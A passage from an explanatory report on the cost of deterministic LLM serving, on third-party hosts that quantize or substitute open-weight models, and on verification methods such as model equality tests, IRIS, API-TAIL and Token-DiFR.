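With settings tuned for each level of traffic, Detent's average latency per token was 1.04 to 1.17 times normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes. In separate measurements, Xin and colleagues found that throughput was 93% to 96% of normal in tests at a temperature of zero, and 84% to 92% in a test with 1,024-token answers and seeded random sampling. The second setup is probably closer to what customers of the newest models would need, because OpenAI and Anthropic no longer let them set the temperature to zero.

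Xin and colleagues also gave ordinary SGLang the same 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of traffic. With the Qwen model, the wording changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. With Llama, the wording changed on 484 and the final answer on 16. Determinism would make answers repeatable for customers, but overall accuracy was about the same with and without it.

Detent is fast only if the traffic resembles the sample. When Xin and colleagues ran the Qwen model on long documents with values tuned for chat, each token took 4.17 times as long as with the right values, and the typical wait for the first token rose from about a quarter of a second to almost five seconds. The provider could retune the values, but outputs are guaranteed to match only while the values stay the same, so it would have to choose between slow service and breaking that guarantee.

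### From speed to money

Determinism can increase latency much more than cost. Cost depends mainly on throughput, the number of tokens a machine produces in a given time. Suppose a server can answer 100 requests a minute and receives 95. If determinism reduces its capacity by 10%, it can answer only 90, so the queue grows by five requests every minute. After an hour, 300 requests are waiting and a new customer waits more than three minutes, but each answer costs only 11% more.

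Similarly, in Xin and colleagues' most extreme tests, the existing deterministic modes took six to nine times as long as Detent, but their queues were growing throughout. When each system ran within its own capacity, the existing modes took about twice as long in the cases the team checked.

To see what a loss of throughput does to profit, imagine a provider that sells tokens at $10 per million and spends $5 per million on the machines that produce them. If throughput falls by a fraction $d$, the machines cost the same but produce fewer tokens, so the cost per million becomes

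$$\frac{\$5}{1-d}$$

| Fall in throughput | Cost per million tokens | Profit at $10 | Price that keeps profit per machine the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.00 | $5.00 | $10.00 |
| 10% | $5.56 | $4.44 | $11.11 |
| 56% | $11.36 | −$1.36 | $22.73 |

The last column matters if the provider is short of chips. A machine produces fewer tokens when it serves deterministically, so the provider has to earn more per token to match what it would earn by using the machine for ordinary requests.

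A modest surcharge would cover a 10% loss. Doubling the price, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for fast mode, would far more than cover it, but would not quite make up for a 56% loss.

The surcharge would be much higher if only a few customers wanted determinism and everyone shared the same machines. Suppose one request in eleven must be deterministic, as in Gond and colleagues' example, and the customer who sent it pays for slowing down all eleven. The slowdown adds $6.36 to the cost of every million tokens the server produces, so that customer would owe about $70 per million of their own tokens on top of the usual $10. With LLM-42, the server slows only from 931 to 911 tokens per second, and the same calculation gives a surcharge of about $1.20.

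Running cost was therefore a good reason not to sell determinism in 2025, but it has become a weaker one. The absence of such an option in December 2026 still proves little, because Detent appeared only in November and a large provider would want more time to test it. Xin and colleagues tested open-weight models with no more than 70 billion parameters, and outsiders cannot tell what the method would cost on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. By contrast, hosts that use vLLM or SGLang can turn on a deterministic mode without building anything, but they would have to accept its slower speed and its gaps.

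### The cost of a frozen configuration

Every method so far assumes that the provider changes nothing else. Cankaya got bit-for-bit identical results only with the same GPU model, the same software versions, the same quantization and the same division of the model across chips. Two cards of the same model gave the same results even in different companies' data centers. Small firmware differences had no effect, but major updates to the software libraries changed the model's internal values by 1% to 5%.

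Quantization and numerical precision had the largest effect on outputs, followed by the attention kernel and the GPU model. Batch size had one of the smaller effects, so a provider could pay for batch-invariant serving and still lose reproducibility with its next software update.

Mixing chips causes the same problem. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that Nvidia's matrix circuits round differently from one GPU generation to the next, in ways Nvidia does not document. The software also adapts to each chip. In the paper's tests on three types of GPU, the same automatic tuning chose the same settings on all three for only three of nine typical calculations.

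The ReproFuse system uses the chip's general arithmetic units, which follow a published standard, instead of its matrix circuits. It also fixes the order of every addition. With these changes, the model's linear layers, which do most of the computation, gave identical bits on all three types of GPU. ReproFuse was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the best earlier method for making different GPUs agree, but that method is slow because it does all its arithmetic at high precision. ReproFuse also does not cover the rest of the model or chips from other makers.

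Deterministic serving would be especially restrictive for a provider such as Anthropic, which serves Claude on three kinds of chip. Each repeated request would have to run on the same kind of chip as the original. If those chips were busy, the customer would have to wait, even if others were idle. When newer chips or software made serving cheaper, the provider would have to keep some old systems running or end the guarantee.

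Even the prompt can change without anyone noticing. Llama 3.2's standard template, for example, inserts the current date. When Cooper and colleagues ran tests past midnight, the date change alone altered up to 37.6% of the outputs. This looked like a hardware problem until they held the date constant.

A provider could limit these costs by promising identical outputs only for a month or until a version code changed. That would suit a developer who reruns the same tests every day, but not an auditor who wants to replay a decision from last year.

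Cankaya points out a less expensive way to support audits: a provider could keep its fast kernels and record the batch size each time the model runs, which adds one whole number to the log. With that number and a description of the hardware and software, someone else can repeat the calculation exactly. Cankaya even reproduced the results of several types of Nvidia GPU on an ordinary CPU. Auditors could then check outputs by re-running the calculation, with almost no loss of speed for the provider, although customers could still get different answers to the same request. High running costs therefore cannot explain a provider's refusal to keep such a record, though it might still object to revealing details of its systems.

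### Why developers want determinism for themselves

Repeatable outputs are also useful to developers in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Usually, a fast serving program runs the model to produce the answers, and a separate training program recalculates how probable each token was. If the two programs round numbers differently, the training program adjusts the weights as though a slightly different model had written the answers.

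The difference can ruin a training run. When Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, the model's scores collapsed partway through. Making the two programs' results match bit for bit prevented the collapse, but so did correcting for the difference, which means a developer can train models without determinism.

Xin and colleagues found that with ordinary software the two programs agreed exactly on between 1% and 48% of tokens. They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a recipe already known to be unstable. With ordinary software, the model's score on a mathematics competition fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. With Detent, training remained stable but took 18% more time per token.

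At least one large developer has built deterministic software for its own use. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, describes batch-invariant kernels that give matching bits in training and in serving "with minimal performance overhead". DeepSeek wanted them to help debug, study unstable training runs and keep the later stages of training consistent. For one operation, its engineers wrote separate kernels for full and partly empty chips and made both add in the same order. The report gives no overall figure for the overhead, but it shows that such kernels can run on a very large model.

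DeepSeek's scheduler sometimes interrupts the model in the middle of an answer to free chips for other work. Restarting those answers from scratch would bias training towards short ones, because short answers are more likely to finish before an interruption. DeepSeek could have avoided this bias by using deterministic software and a fixed seed to regenerate the same answer. It instead saved each token as the model produced it, which takes less compute because the model doesn't have to generate the same tokens twice.

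A developer can have good reasons to use deterministic kernels internally without selling access to them. In training, it controls the traffic, can keep its machines full and can change the configuration between runs without breaking a promise to customers. It has none of these advantages when serving an API. But once it has built the kernels for training, the difficulty of building them no longer explains why its API lacks a deterministic option. The remaining obstacles are the running cost, the need to keep the configuration fixed and uncertainty about whether enough customers would pay.

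DeepSeek's own API may be an example, since its answers did not always repeat in Zhu and Zhang's test. If they were testing V4 with random sampling turned off, DeepSeek had deterministic kernels but was not giving API customers the benefit of them. If they reached an older model or the server was still sampling tokens at random, the result has no bearing on the new kernels.

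## Open models that third-party hosts serve in altered form

DeepSeek and other developers publish their models' weights, so many companies can host the same model and sell access to it. Customers need these hosts because the largest open-weight models don't fit on ordinary machines. Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, needs at least 16 data-center GPUs in a standard setup, as Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) note in *Ventor-QTest*. Hosts all sell Kimi K2 under the same name, but in 2025 customers found that it worked much better at some hosts than at others.

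### Kimi K2 and its hosts

The complaints were about tool calls, the structured text a model outputs to trigger an action in the surrounding software, such as running a search. Moonshot responded with a public test, *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the answers with those from Moonshot's own service.

An early results table counted the answers that ended in a tool call, the answers that ended in ordinary text and the calls that had errors. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some hosts reached only 61% to 72% similarity to the reference on such coarse statistics. These totals can mislead because two services can make the same number of calls on different requests.

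By November 2025 Moonshot was comparing hosts request by request. Let $P$ be the share of a host's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made, and $R$ the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made. The score, called F1, combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Even a perfect host would not score 100%, because the model's answers vary. When Moonshot AI repeatedly tested its own service, it averaged 84% on the K2 0905 model and 76% on K2 Thinking, a version that reasons before it answers. Moonshot set the pass marks lower, at 80% and 73%.

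Ten of the 12 hosts tested on K2 0905 passed. Groq scored 69.5% and Nebius 50.6%. Nebius made about half as many tool calls as Moonshot. On K2 Thinking, nine of 11 hosts passed, and one of the other two missed by less than a percentage point.

Moonshot also checked whether each call had a valid format. On K2 0905, all calls from Moonshot itself and five hosts were valid, but only 72% to 73% of calls from four other hosts were. The standard open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, scored 76% and 73%, so those four hosts may simply have been running standard software.

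*Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's post on vLLM's blog, describes why vLLM at first produced only 218 valid tool calls when the engineer expected more than 1,200. The software left out a marker that tells the model its turn has begun, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text. It also garbled empty messages and rejected calls whose names were in a slightly different format.

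After the engineer and Moonshot fixed the main problems, vLLM produced 1,007 valid tool calls. Its F1 score was 83.6%, almost the same as when Moonshot tested itself. Another 318 calls failed the format check, and the engineer found that the model sometimes called tools the request had not offered. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which vLLM lacked. A host could therefore run Moonshot's published weights unaltered and still have about a quarter of its tool calls fail.

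Moonshot advised hosts to update their software, correct the names of earlier calls and force the model to follow the required format. Some hosts published their own findings. Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap* describes a fault that, under heavy load, ended about one in a hundred requests to the later Kimi K2.5 while the model was still thinking, before it had called the tool.

Moonshot competes with these hosts, so it is not a neutral judge. Its newsletter about the results, *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), also promoted Moonshot's own API as a "major performance boost" for tool calls. But Moonshot published half of the test requests, so hosts can check its findings. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* also offers an adapted version of the test.

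Moonshot replaced the test in 2026 with the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which it released with Kimi K2.6. It first checks that a host applies the right settings, then tests image reading, long mathematical answers, tool calls and software engineering. Moonshot included the mathematics partly to expose damage from quantization that shorter tests miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

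In the announcement, *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot said that wrong sampling settings caused many of the odd results users had reported. It also found widespread differences between hosts and its own service. It promised a public leaderboard but gave scores only for its own API, so the November 2025 results are still the more useful guide to individual hosts, although they describe older models.

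### What quantization saves

A host gains nothing when its software garbles tool calls, but it can save a lot of money through quantization. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB if each parameter uses 16 bits, or two bytes. At 4 bits it takes up 35 GB:

$$70\ \text{billion} \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 140\ \text{GB} \qquad\qquad 70\ \text{billion} \times 0.5\ \text{bytes} = 35\ \text{GB}$$

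With 80 GB GPUs, the 16-bit version needs two, while the 4-bit version fits on one and leaves 45 GB free for customers' requests. The GPU also reads less data from memory to generate each token. In the earlier example, a provider sells a million tokens for $10 and spends $5 on the machines. If half as many machines could produce the same number of tokens, its profit would rise from $5 to $7.50 at the same price.

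The saving risks lowering quality because 4 bits can represent only 16 values. The software rounds each parameter to one of these, usually with a separate scale for each small group of parameters.

At 8 bits, which allow 256 values, the damage is often hard to see. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared original and 8-bit versions of several models. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a broad knowledge test in its original form and 77.8% at 8 bits. The smaller Llama 3 8B fell further on a mathematics test, from 20.4% to 15.2%.

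Developers may also choose low precision themselves. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Thinking* describes the model of that name as natively 4-bit, so a host that serves it at 4 bits has not altered it. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 also uses a 4-bit format for its expert sub-networks, which hold most of such a model's parameters. At 16 bits, the whole model would take up 5,600 GB.

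### Disclosed changes, hidden changes and mistakes

Many hosts disclose that they quantize models. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) notes that several hosts on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts, serve open-weight models at 8, 6 or 4 bits to reduce costs and increase throughput. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists 37 services on OpenRouter that sell one of two recent models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B or Google's Gemma-4-31B. Fifteen state that they use 8 bits, eight use a 4-bit format and four use 16 bits.

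The other ten state no precision, so customers can't tell what they are buying. The omission isn't evidence of hidden quantization, which here means that a host lowers the precision and lets customers believe it hasn't. One of the ten is even a service run by the model's own developer.

A disclosed change can still be large. In August 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on a mathematics competition at several hosts. In *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, Willison (2025) reports scores of 93.3% at six hosts, 80% at Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI. CompactifAI openly sells highly compressed models, though it said in a press release that they kept their original accuracy.

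Azure scored low because of a mistake. It was running an old version of vLLM that ignored customers' requests for high reasoning effort and used the medium setting for everyone. Medium effort usually uses fewer tokens, so a customer might have suspected Azure of doing this deliberately to save money. A Microsoft employee explained the cause and said the company had fixed it, and Azure's score rose to 93.3% within the week.

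Model substitution is harder to excuse. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) summarizes *Real Money, Fake Models*, a study of "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models. About 45.8% of the services failed a test of model identity. One claimed to sell GPT-5, but its outputs matched those of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open-weight model. A rounding difference or wrong temperature would not turn one model into another, though a reseller could have connected the wrong model by accident.

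### Comparing two sets of answers

Customers with a trusted copy of the model can test a host without its help. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) collects answers from a host and a reference copy and tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), depends on how similar the answers are within each set and between the two. To compare two answers, it counts the positions at which they have the same token. If $k(y,y')$ is that count, $P$ the reference and $Q$ the host, then

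$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}_{P,P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{Q,Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{P,Q}[k(y,y')]$$

Each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over pairs of answers. Both answers come from the reference in the first term and from the host in the second. In the third term, one answer comes from the reference and the other from the host.

Suppose that each answer is a single token, either "yes" or "no". The reference answers "yes" 90% of the time, and the host does so 70% of the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.82, two host answers match with probability 0.58, and a reference answer matches a host answer with probability 0.66. The MMD is therefore 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66, or 0.08. If the host and the reference had the same probabilities, the MMD would be zero, apart from sampling noise.

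To measure that noise, Gao and colleagues repeatedly drew two sets of answers from the reference and calculated the statistic for each pair of sets. They flagged a host if its result was higher than 95% of these values. In simulations, they asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia, ten times each on average. The test's power, or chance of detecting a real change, had a median of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models.

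The test was much worse at detecting mild quantization. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, it always detected Llama 3.1 8B at 4 bits but detected the 8-bit version only 7% of the time, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine hosts, covering four Llama models, at less than $1 per test. Eleven services differed from the weights that Meta had released, some by more than a different model would have. The test could not identify whether the cause was quantization, a wrong setting or something else, so the results do not prove that any host cheated.

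More recent results give even less reason to fault a host just because its outputs differ from the official service's. In 2026, Wu and colleagues at Tencent tested a DeepSeek model at six hosts. They sent 12 prompts 50 times each, asked for one token per reply and compared the token frequencies with DeepSeek's own probabilities. All six hosts differed significantly from DeepSeek's official service, which passed when they tested it against itself. DeepInfra, which openly served the model at 8 bits, was the closest of the six.

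Wu and colleagues found little relation between these differences and the hosts' scores on difficult science questions. On long computer tasks, one host's success rate fell from 83% on the tasks that needed the least model output to 14% on those that needed the most. But longer tasks are likely to be harder, and the gap between that host and the comparison service did not widen steadily as tasks got longer.

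### When only some answers come from another model

A host might try to save money unnoticed by substituting a cheaper model for only some requests. Cai and colleagues tested whether existing methods could detect substitution, including partial substitution, and found serious weaknesses in every method that used only text.

Programs trained on 10,000 answers from a model and 10,000 from its 8-bit version told the two apart with 48% to 52% accuracy, no better than guessing. Similar programs had earlier told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. Asking the model what it was did not help either, because models seldom stated their own size or precision correctly.

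Gao and colleagues' test could detect an 8-bit version of a larger Llama model when every answer came from that version. When only a fifth of the answers did, the test flagged it about as often as it raised false alarms. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several hosts with random sampling turned off, and none of the hosts' answers exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the models.

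Log-probabilities were more informative because even small changes in the weights alter them. But to check them, a customer needs a reference copy of the model and a host that provides log-probabilities. They also varied slightly across software and chips, so the customer would have to decide how much difference to allow.

Zhang and colleagues' IRIS, published in July 2026, checks whether a service is running the model it advertises, using only the text the service returns. It repeatedly prompts the service for something random, such as a coin flip or a string of digits. Language models are poor at producing random numbers, and each is biased in its own way. IRIS trains a classifier on answers from a trusted service and from likely substitutes, using 179 features such as how often each digit appears and how long the runs are. It then counts the answers that look unusual for the advertised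 model.

This count can also reveal how much traffic goes to the substitute. If $\alpha$ is the share of unusual answers from the advertised model, $q$ the share from the substitute and $f$ the share from the service under test, the estimated fraction of substituted requests is

$$\hat\epsilon = \frac{f-\alpha}{q-\alpha}$$

If these shares are 2%, 62% and 20%, the host is substituting 30% of requests. In tests on commercial models, IRIS detected substitution at that rate 85% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. These figures cover only pairs of models that IRIS could tell apart well enough.

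The 1.7% is the false-alarm rate when answers come from the same service as the reference, not the chance of accusing an honest host. When Zhang and colleagues compared hosts that sold the same model, IRIS flagged 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to real differences in quantization and kernels. IRIS can therefore detect that two services behave differently, but a flag alone does not show whether one of them is substituting a model.

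The ratio used earlier to weigh evidence of cheating shows how little such a flag is worth. Suppose that IRIS flags every dishonest host, and that the hosts in those 15 pairs were all honest. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{cheating})}{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{honest})} = \frac{1}{14/15} \approx 1.07$$

A flag alone would hardly change the odds that a host was cheating. The evidence would be much stronger if IRIS also identified the substitute as a particular cheaper model.

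### Allowing for honest differences

API-TAIL, which Mei and colleagues published in October 2026, tries to separate substitution from the ordinary differences between hosts. The customer runs a copy of the advertised model and uses it to score each of the host's replies. At every token, the copy calculates how surprising the host's choice was and how much surprise to expect on average. If $s_t$ is the surprise at token $t$, $H_t$ the expected surprise and $\sigma_t^2$ its variance, the score for the whole reply is

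$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

For example, a reply with a total surprise of 110, where the model expected 80 with a standard deviation of 8, scores 3.75.

A host that uses a higher temperature than expected makes all of its replies somewhat more surprising, while one that occasionally uses another model produces a few very surprising replies. API-TAIL first adjusts the temperature in its calculation until the average score is close to zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3.

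API-TAIL flags a host only if it returns more unusual replies than almost any honest configuration would. Mei and colleagues set this limit by generating answers under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, including different temperatures, repetition penalties and lower precisions. In the main tests, the limit was between five and eight unusual replies out of 200.

API-TAIL's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 services that Mei and colleagues classed as honest. They classified the services using the hosts' own descriptions and a short test of the temperature setting, so they could not be certain that all 26 were honest. To measure how well API-TAIL detects substitution, they mixed real replies from other models with replies from the advertised one. The table shows how often it detected the substitute with 200 requests.

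| Advertised model and length of replies | Substitute | 5% substituted | 10% substituted | 25% substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | Qwen3.6-27B from an outside host | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B from an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |
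| Gemma-4-31B, long | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

API-TAIL usually detected substitutes from another model family but had trouble with the previous Qwen release. At a 10% substitution rate and with long replies, it detected that release 69% of the time when a third-party host served it, but never when the developer did. Both substitutes had the same model name, so the serving configuration probably caused the difference.

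API-TAIL cannot reliably detect hidden quantization because it counts 8-bit and 4-bit versions as legitimate. Services that used another 4-bit format passed when replies were short, but API-TAIL often flagged some of them when replies were long. It also flagged a disclosed system prompt, a standing instruction that the host adds to every request, in 79% of tests with short replies and 99% with long ones. A flag could therefore mean that the host added an instruction rather than used another model.

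All these tests assume that the host treats test requests like ordinary ones. A host that recognized a test could answer it with the advertised model, so a pass is weaker evidence of honesty when the host knows what the test looks like.

### The cost of natural variation

Suppose a host answers 10% of requests with a different model, whose answers never match the reference. If an honest host's answers always matched, a single mismatch would reveal the substitution. The chance of missing the substitution in $n$ requests would be $0.9^n$, which falls below 5% at 29 requests.

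If honest answers also differ some of the time, the customer has to notice a small rise in the rate of mismatches. Let $p_0$ be the mismatch rate of an honest host and $p_1$ that of the dishonest one. For a 5% false-alarm rate and a 95% chance of detection, the number of requests is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{1.645^2\left(\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

| Mismatches at an honest host | Mismatches with 10% substitution | Requests needed |
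|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 29 |
| 20% | 28% | about 300 |
| 50% | 55% | about 1,080 |

Customers can still afford a thousand short requests, but they seldom know the correct mismatch rate for an honest host. If honest hosts' rates range from 20% to 30% because their chips and settings differ, a dishonest host's rate of 28% falls within the normal range. Sending more requests would measure that rate more precisely but could not show what caused it.

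A host that has altered a model can always blame unusual answers on batching, a different chip or a software update. Because these can also change the answers of an unaltered model, the customer cannot tell whether the explanation is true without more information from the host.

Mei and colleagues encountered this problem. When they set the limits high enough to pass every legitimate configuration, their adaptation of Gao and colleagues' test never detected 10% substitution with 200 requests. When they tightened the limits by removing repetition penalties from the list of legitimate configurations, API-TAIL flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 26.9% of tests with short replies.

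Deterministic serving would remove part of this excuse, but only for a customer who knew the host's full configuration. A check that uses a shared random seed can tolerate small numerical differences, but it also requires knowing the host's settings.

### From hosts to closed developers

Customers cannot use most of these methods to check OpenAI or Anthropic, because they have no reference copy of a closed model. Wu and colleagues' test can work without a reference copy, but it requires log-probabilities from a trusted service. IRIS requires only text from a trusted service, so a customer could use it to compare a reseller's GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's own API. Customers cannot check OpenAI's API this way, because there is no more authoritative service to compare it with.

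Customers can compare the current answers from a developer's service with their own records of its past answers. A difference would show that something had changed, but not whether it was the weights, the settings or a safety filter. It also would not show whether the service originally matched its description.

The rates of deviation among hosts and resellers do not apply to developers of closed models either. A host competes with many others selling the same model, largely on price and speed, and customers may blame the developer for poor answers. The developer of a closed model has no competitors selling the same weights, and it takes the blame itself. It also defines what the genuine model is. If OpenAI quantized a model before release and published test scores for that version, customers would be getting what it advertised, but they would have a complaint if it promised to keep a snapshot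 fixed and later lowered its precision.

The developer of a closed model saves as much memory as a host does by going from 16 bits to 4, so a shortage of chips could give it a motive to quantize. Its engineers could also alter the model's outputs by accident, through the same kinds of mistakes as Azure's. Neither possibility is evidence of what happened in a particular case.

Withholding log-probabilities for security reasons has a documented precedent. Cai and colleagues note that several large providers removed or restricted a setting for adjusting token scores after researchers showed they could use it to reconstruct a model's full set of scores.

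Some recent GPUs can provide assurance without revealing the scores. They run a model in a protected area and issue a signed report of the software and weights inside it. Cai and colleagues tested this with an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU and found that it reduced throughput by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. For a closed model, such a report could show that the weights had not changed since an earlier date, without the provider having to publish them. The provider would have to let outsiders inspect enough of its serving software to interpret the report, which may be a greater obstacle than the loss of speed.

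## Checking a provider's work with a shared random seed

Two copies of the same model write different text if they draw different random numbers, so a customer who compares a provider's output with a reference copy's has to allow for chance. If both copies use the same seed, most of the difference disappears. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues published Token-DiFR, a test that uses a shared seed in this way. It tolerates rounding differences, so the provider doesn't need deterministic kernels.

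### How the test works

Most modern serving programs, including vLLM, choose tokens by a method called Gumbel-max sampling. The server draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary, multiplies it by the temperature and adds it to the token's score. The token with the highest total wins. To get each random number $g$, the computer picks a number $u$ evenly between 0 and 1 and calculates

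$$g = -\ln(-\ln u)$$

With noise from this distribution, the sampler picks each token with exactly the probability the temperature formula gives. The seed determines all the noise, so anyone with the seed and the model can work out which token the sampler should have picked.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the temperature is 1. An outside verifier runs a trusted copy of the model, but the provider has secretly switched to a cheaper one.

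| Token | Verifier's score | Noise from the seed | Verifier's total | Cheaper model's score | Cheaper model's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 2.0 | −0.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| no | 1.5 | 0.9 | **2.4** | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| maybe | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Over many seeds, the genuine model would answer "yes" 57% of the time, but with this seed it answers "no". "No" leads by 0.7, so an honest provider whose scores differed by 0.01 would also answer "no". The cheaper model answers "yes" with the same seed.

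The Token-DiFR score is the gap between the verifier's token $v$ and the provider's token $p$, using the verifier's own model scores $y$ and the shared noise:

$$\delta = (y_v + T g_v) - (y_p + T g_p)$$

Here the gap is 2.4 − 1.7, or 0.7. If the tokens match, the gap is zero. Honest copies usually differ only when two totals are almost tied, so their gaps tend to be small. A single gap is weak evidence, so the verifier caps extreme values, averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest copies.

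The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's whole answer to its copy of the model, which computes the scores at every position together. This is often three to five times as fast as generating an answer. One mismatch also doesn't affect the rest of the comparison, because the copy always computes each position's scores from the provider's earlier tokens.

### How well it detects changes

Karvonen and colleagues had three open-weight models answer 2,000 prompts, first in several honest setups and then with one deliberate change at a time. In most honest setups, the provider and verifier chose the same token at least 98% of the time.

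A model quantized to 4 bits still produced the same token as the full model 92% to 93% of the time, so only the remaining tokens could provide evidence of the quantization. With Llama 3.1 8B, the gap rounded to zero for 99% of the honest tokens, but it was above 1.04 for 1% of the tokens from the 4-bit version.

The researchers measured detection by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen altered batch of text scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For the 4-bit version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to test, AUC was 0.9993 with 300 tokens. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1% of honest batches, the corresponding figure was 0.977 with 300 tokens and 1.000 with 1,000 tokens.

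Milder changes took more text to detect. One was storing the key-value cache, which holds a model's intermediate results for earlier tokens, in 8 bits. On the same Qwen model, AUC for this change was 0.92 at 300 tokens and 0.998 at 3,000. Token-DiFR could also detect 8-bit weights within a few thousand tokens, whereas the text classifiers that Cai and colleagues tried had done no better than guessing.

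A shared seed makes cheating easier to detect and harder to disguise. Without one, a verifier can still measure the probability its own copy of the model assigns to each of the provider's tokens, but it needs about five to ten times as many samples to detect changes such as quantization. A provider can also defeat this test by adjusting the temperature. When Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature of a 4-bit Llama model to 0.89, the average of this measure returned to the level expected of an honest provider, and detection fell almost to chance. Token-DiFR still detected the change because the tokens had to match the particular random noise generated from the seed, not just be plausible on average.

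Results were weaker when the provider and verifier used different hardware or software. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the match rate fell to 97% on an older type of GPU and to 95% with another serving program. The version with an 8-bit cache scored higher than that, at 96%, so Karvonen and colleagues left the other serving program out of their main set of honest setups. This was a judgment about how much variation a customer should accept.

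Even without that program, the range of honest results was wide enough to hide a small change. When the provider raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, AUC for the Qwen model was only 0.77 after 10,000 tokens. With matching hardware and software, the test detected this change within a few thousand tokens.

### Five hosts of a Llama model

At a temperature of zero there is no noise, so the verifier needs no seed and only checks whether the provider chose the top token. In November 2025 Karvonen and colleagues used this zero-temperature check to test five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, collecting about 500,000 tokens from each.

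Groq's score fell between those of a 16-bit reference copy and a copy with an 8-bit cache, consistent with the near-16-bit service it advertised. SiliconFlow advertised 8 bits, and its score was close to that of an 8-bit copy. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. The researchers found that Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older conversation format and system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. The test detected this mismatch in specification but did not show how it affected quality.

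A provider could pass this version of the test by running the genuine model only when a customer asks for a temperature of zero. To check ordinary requests, customers need the provider to accept a seed and say how it turns the seed into noise. According to the 2026 conference version of the paper by Karvonen and colleagues, a verifier could then check any request from the logs, even long after the provider answered it.

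### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

A provider can also send evidence from inside the model. TOPLOC, an earlier system, records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer and packs them into a compact code. Activation-DiFR, also by Karvonen and colleagues, combines all the values in that layer into a few numbers, using random weights that the provider and verifier share. The verifier runs the same text through its own copy of the model and compares the results.

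These fingerprints work even when the tokens match, so they need much less text. Activation-DiFR reached an AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit quantization with two tokens. It needed about 0.3 bytes of extra data per token to detect an 8-bit cache equally well on Llama 3.1 8B, half as much as TOPLOC. It needed 7.25 bytes to detect mismatched GPUs on the larger Qwen model, while TOPLOC needed 32.

Neither method needs a shared sampling seed, but neither can show that the model chose the text. A provider could write an answer by any means, run it through the genuine model and send valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues' own figures leave some room for profit in this, although they argue that the provider would gain little because it still has to run the genuine model. If reading text is three to five times as fast as generating it, a provider could write answers with a small model and fingerprint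 them with the large one for 20% to 33% of the usual cost, plus the cost of the small model. Token-DiFR would detect this wherever the small model's token differed from the one the large model would have produced with the shared seed.

### Cryptographic proofs

Token-DiFR and fingerprints require the verifier to have the weights, but a cryptographic proof doesn't. The provider first publishes a commitment, a code calculated from the weights that it can't later claim came from different weights. It then sends a proof that the committed weights produce a given answer. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing anything else about the weights.

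Cryptographic proofs of inference take far more computation than generating the answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove one inference by a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The paper's method takes milliseconds, but it lacks the full cryptographic guarantee and relies on measured differences between models.

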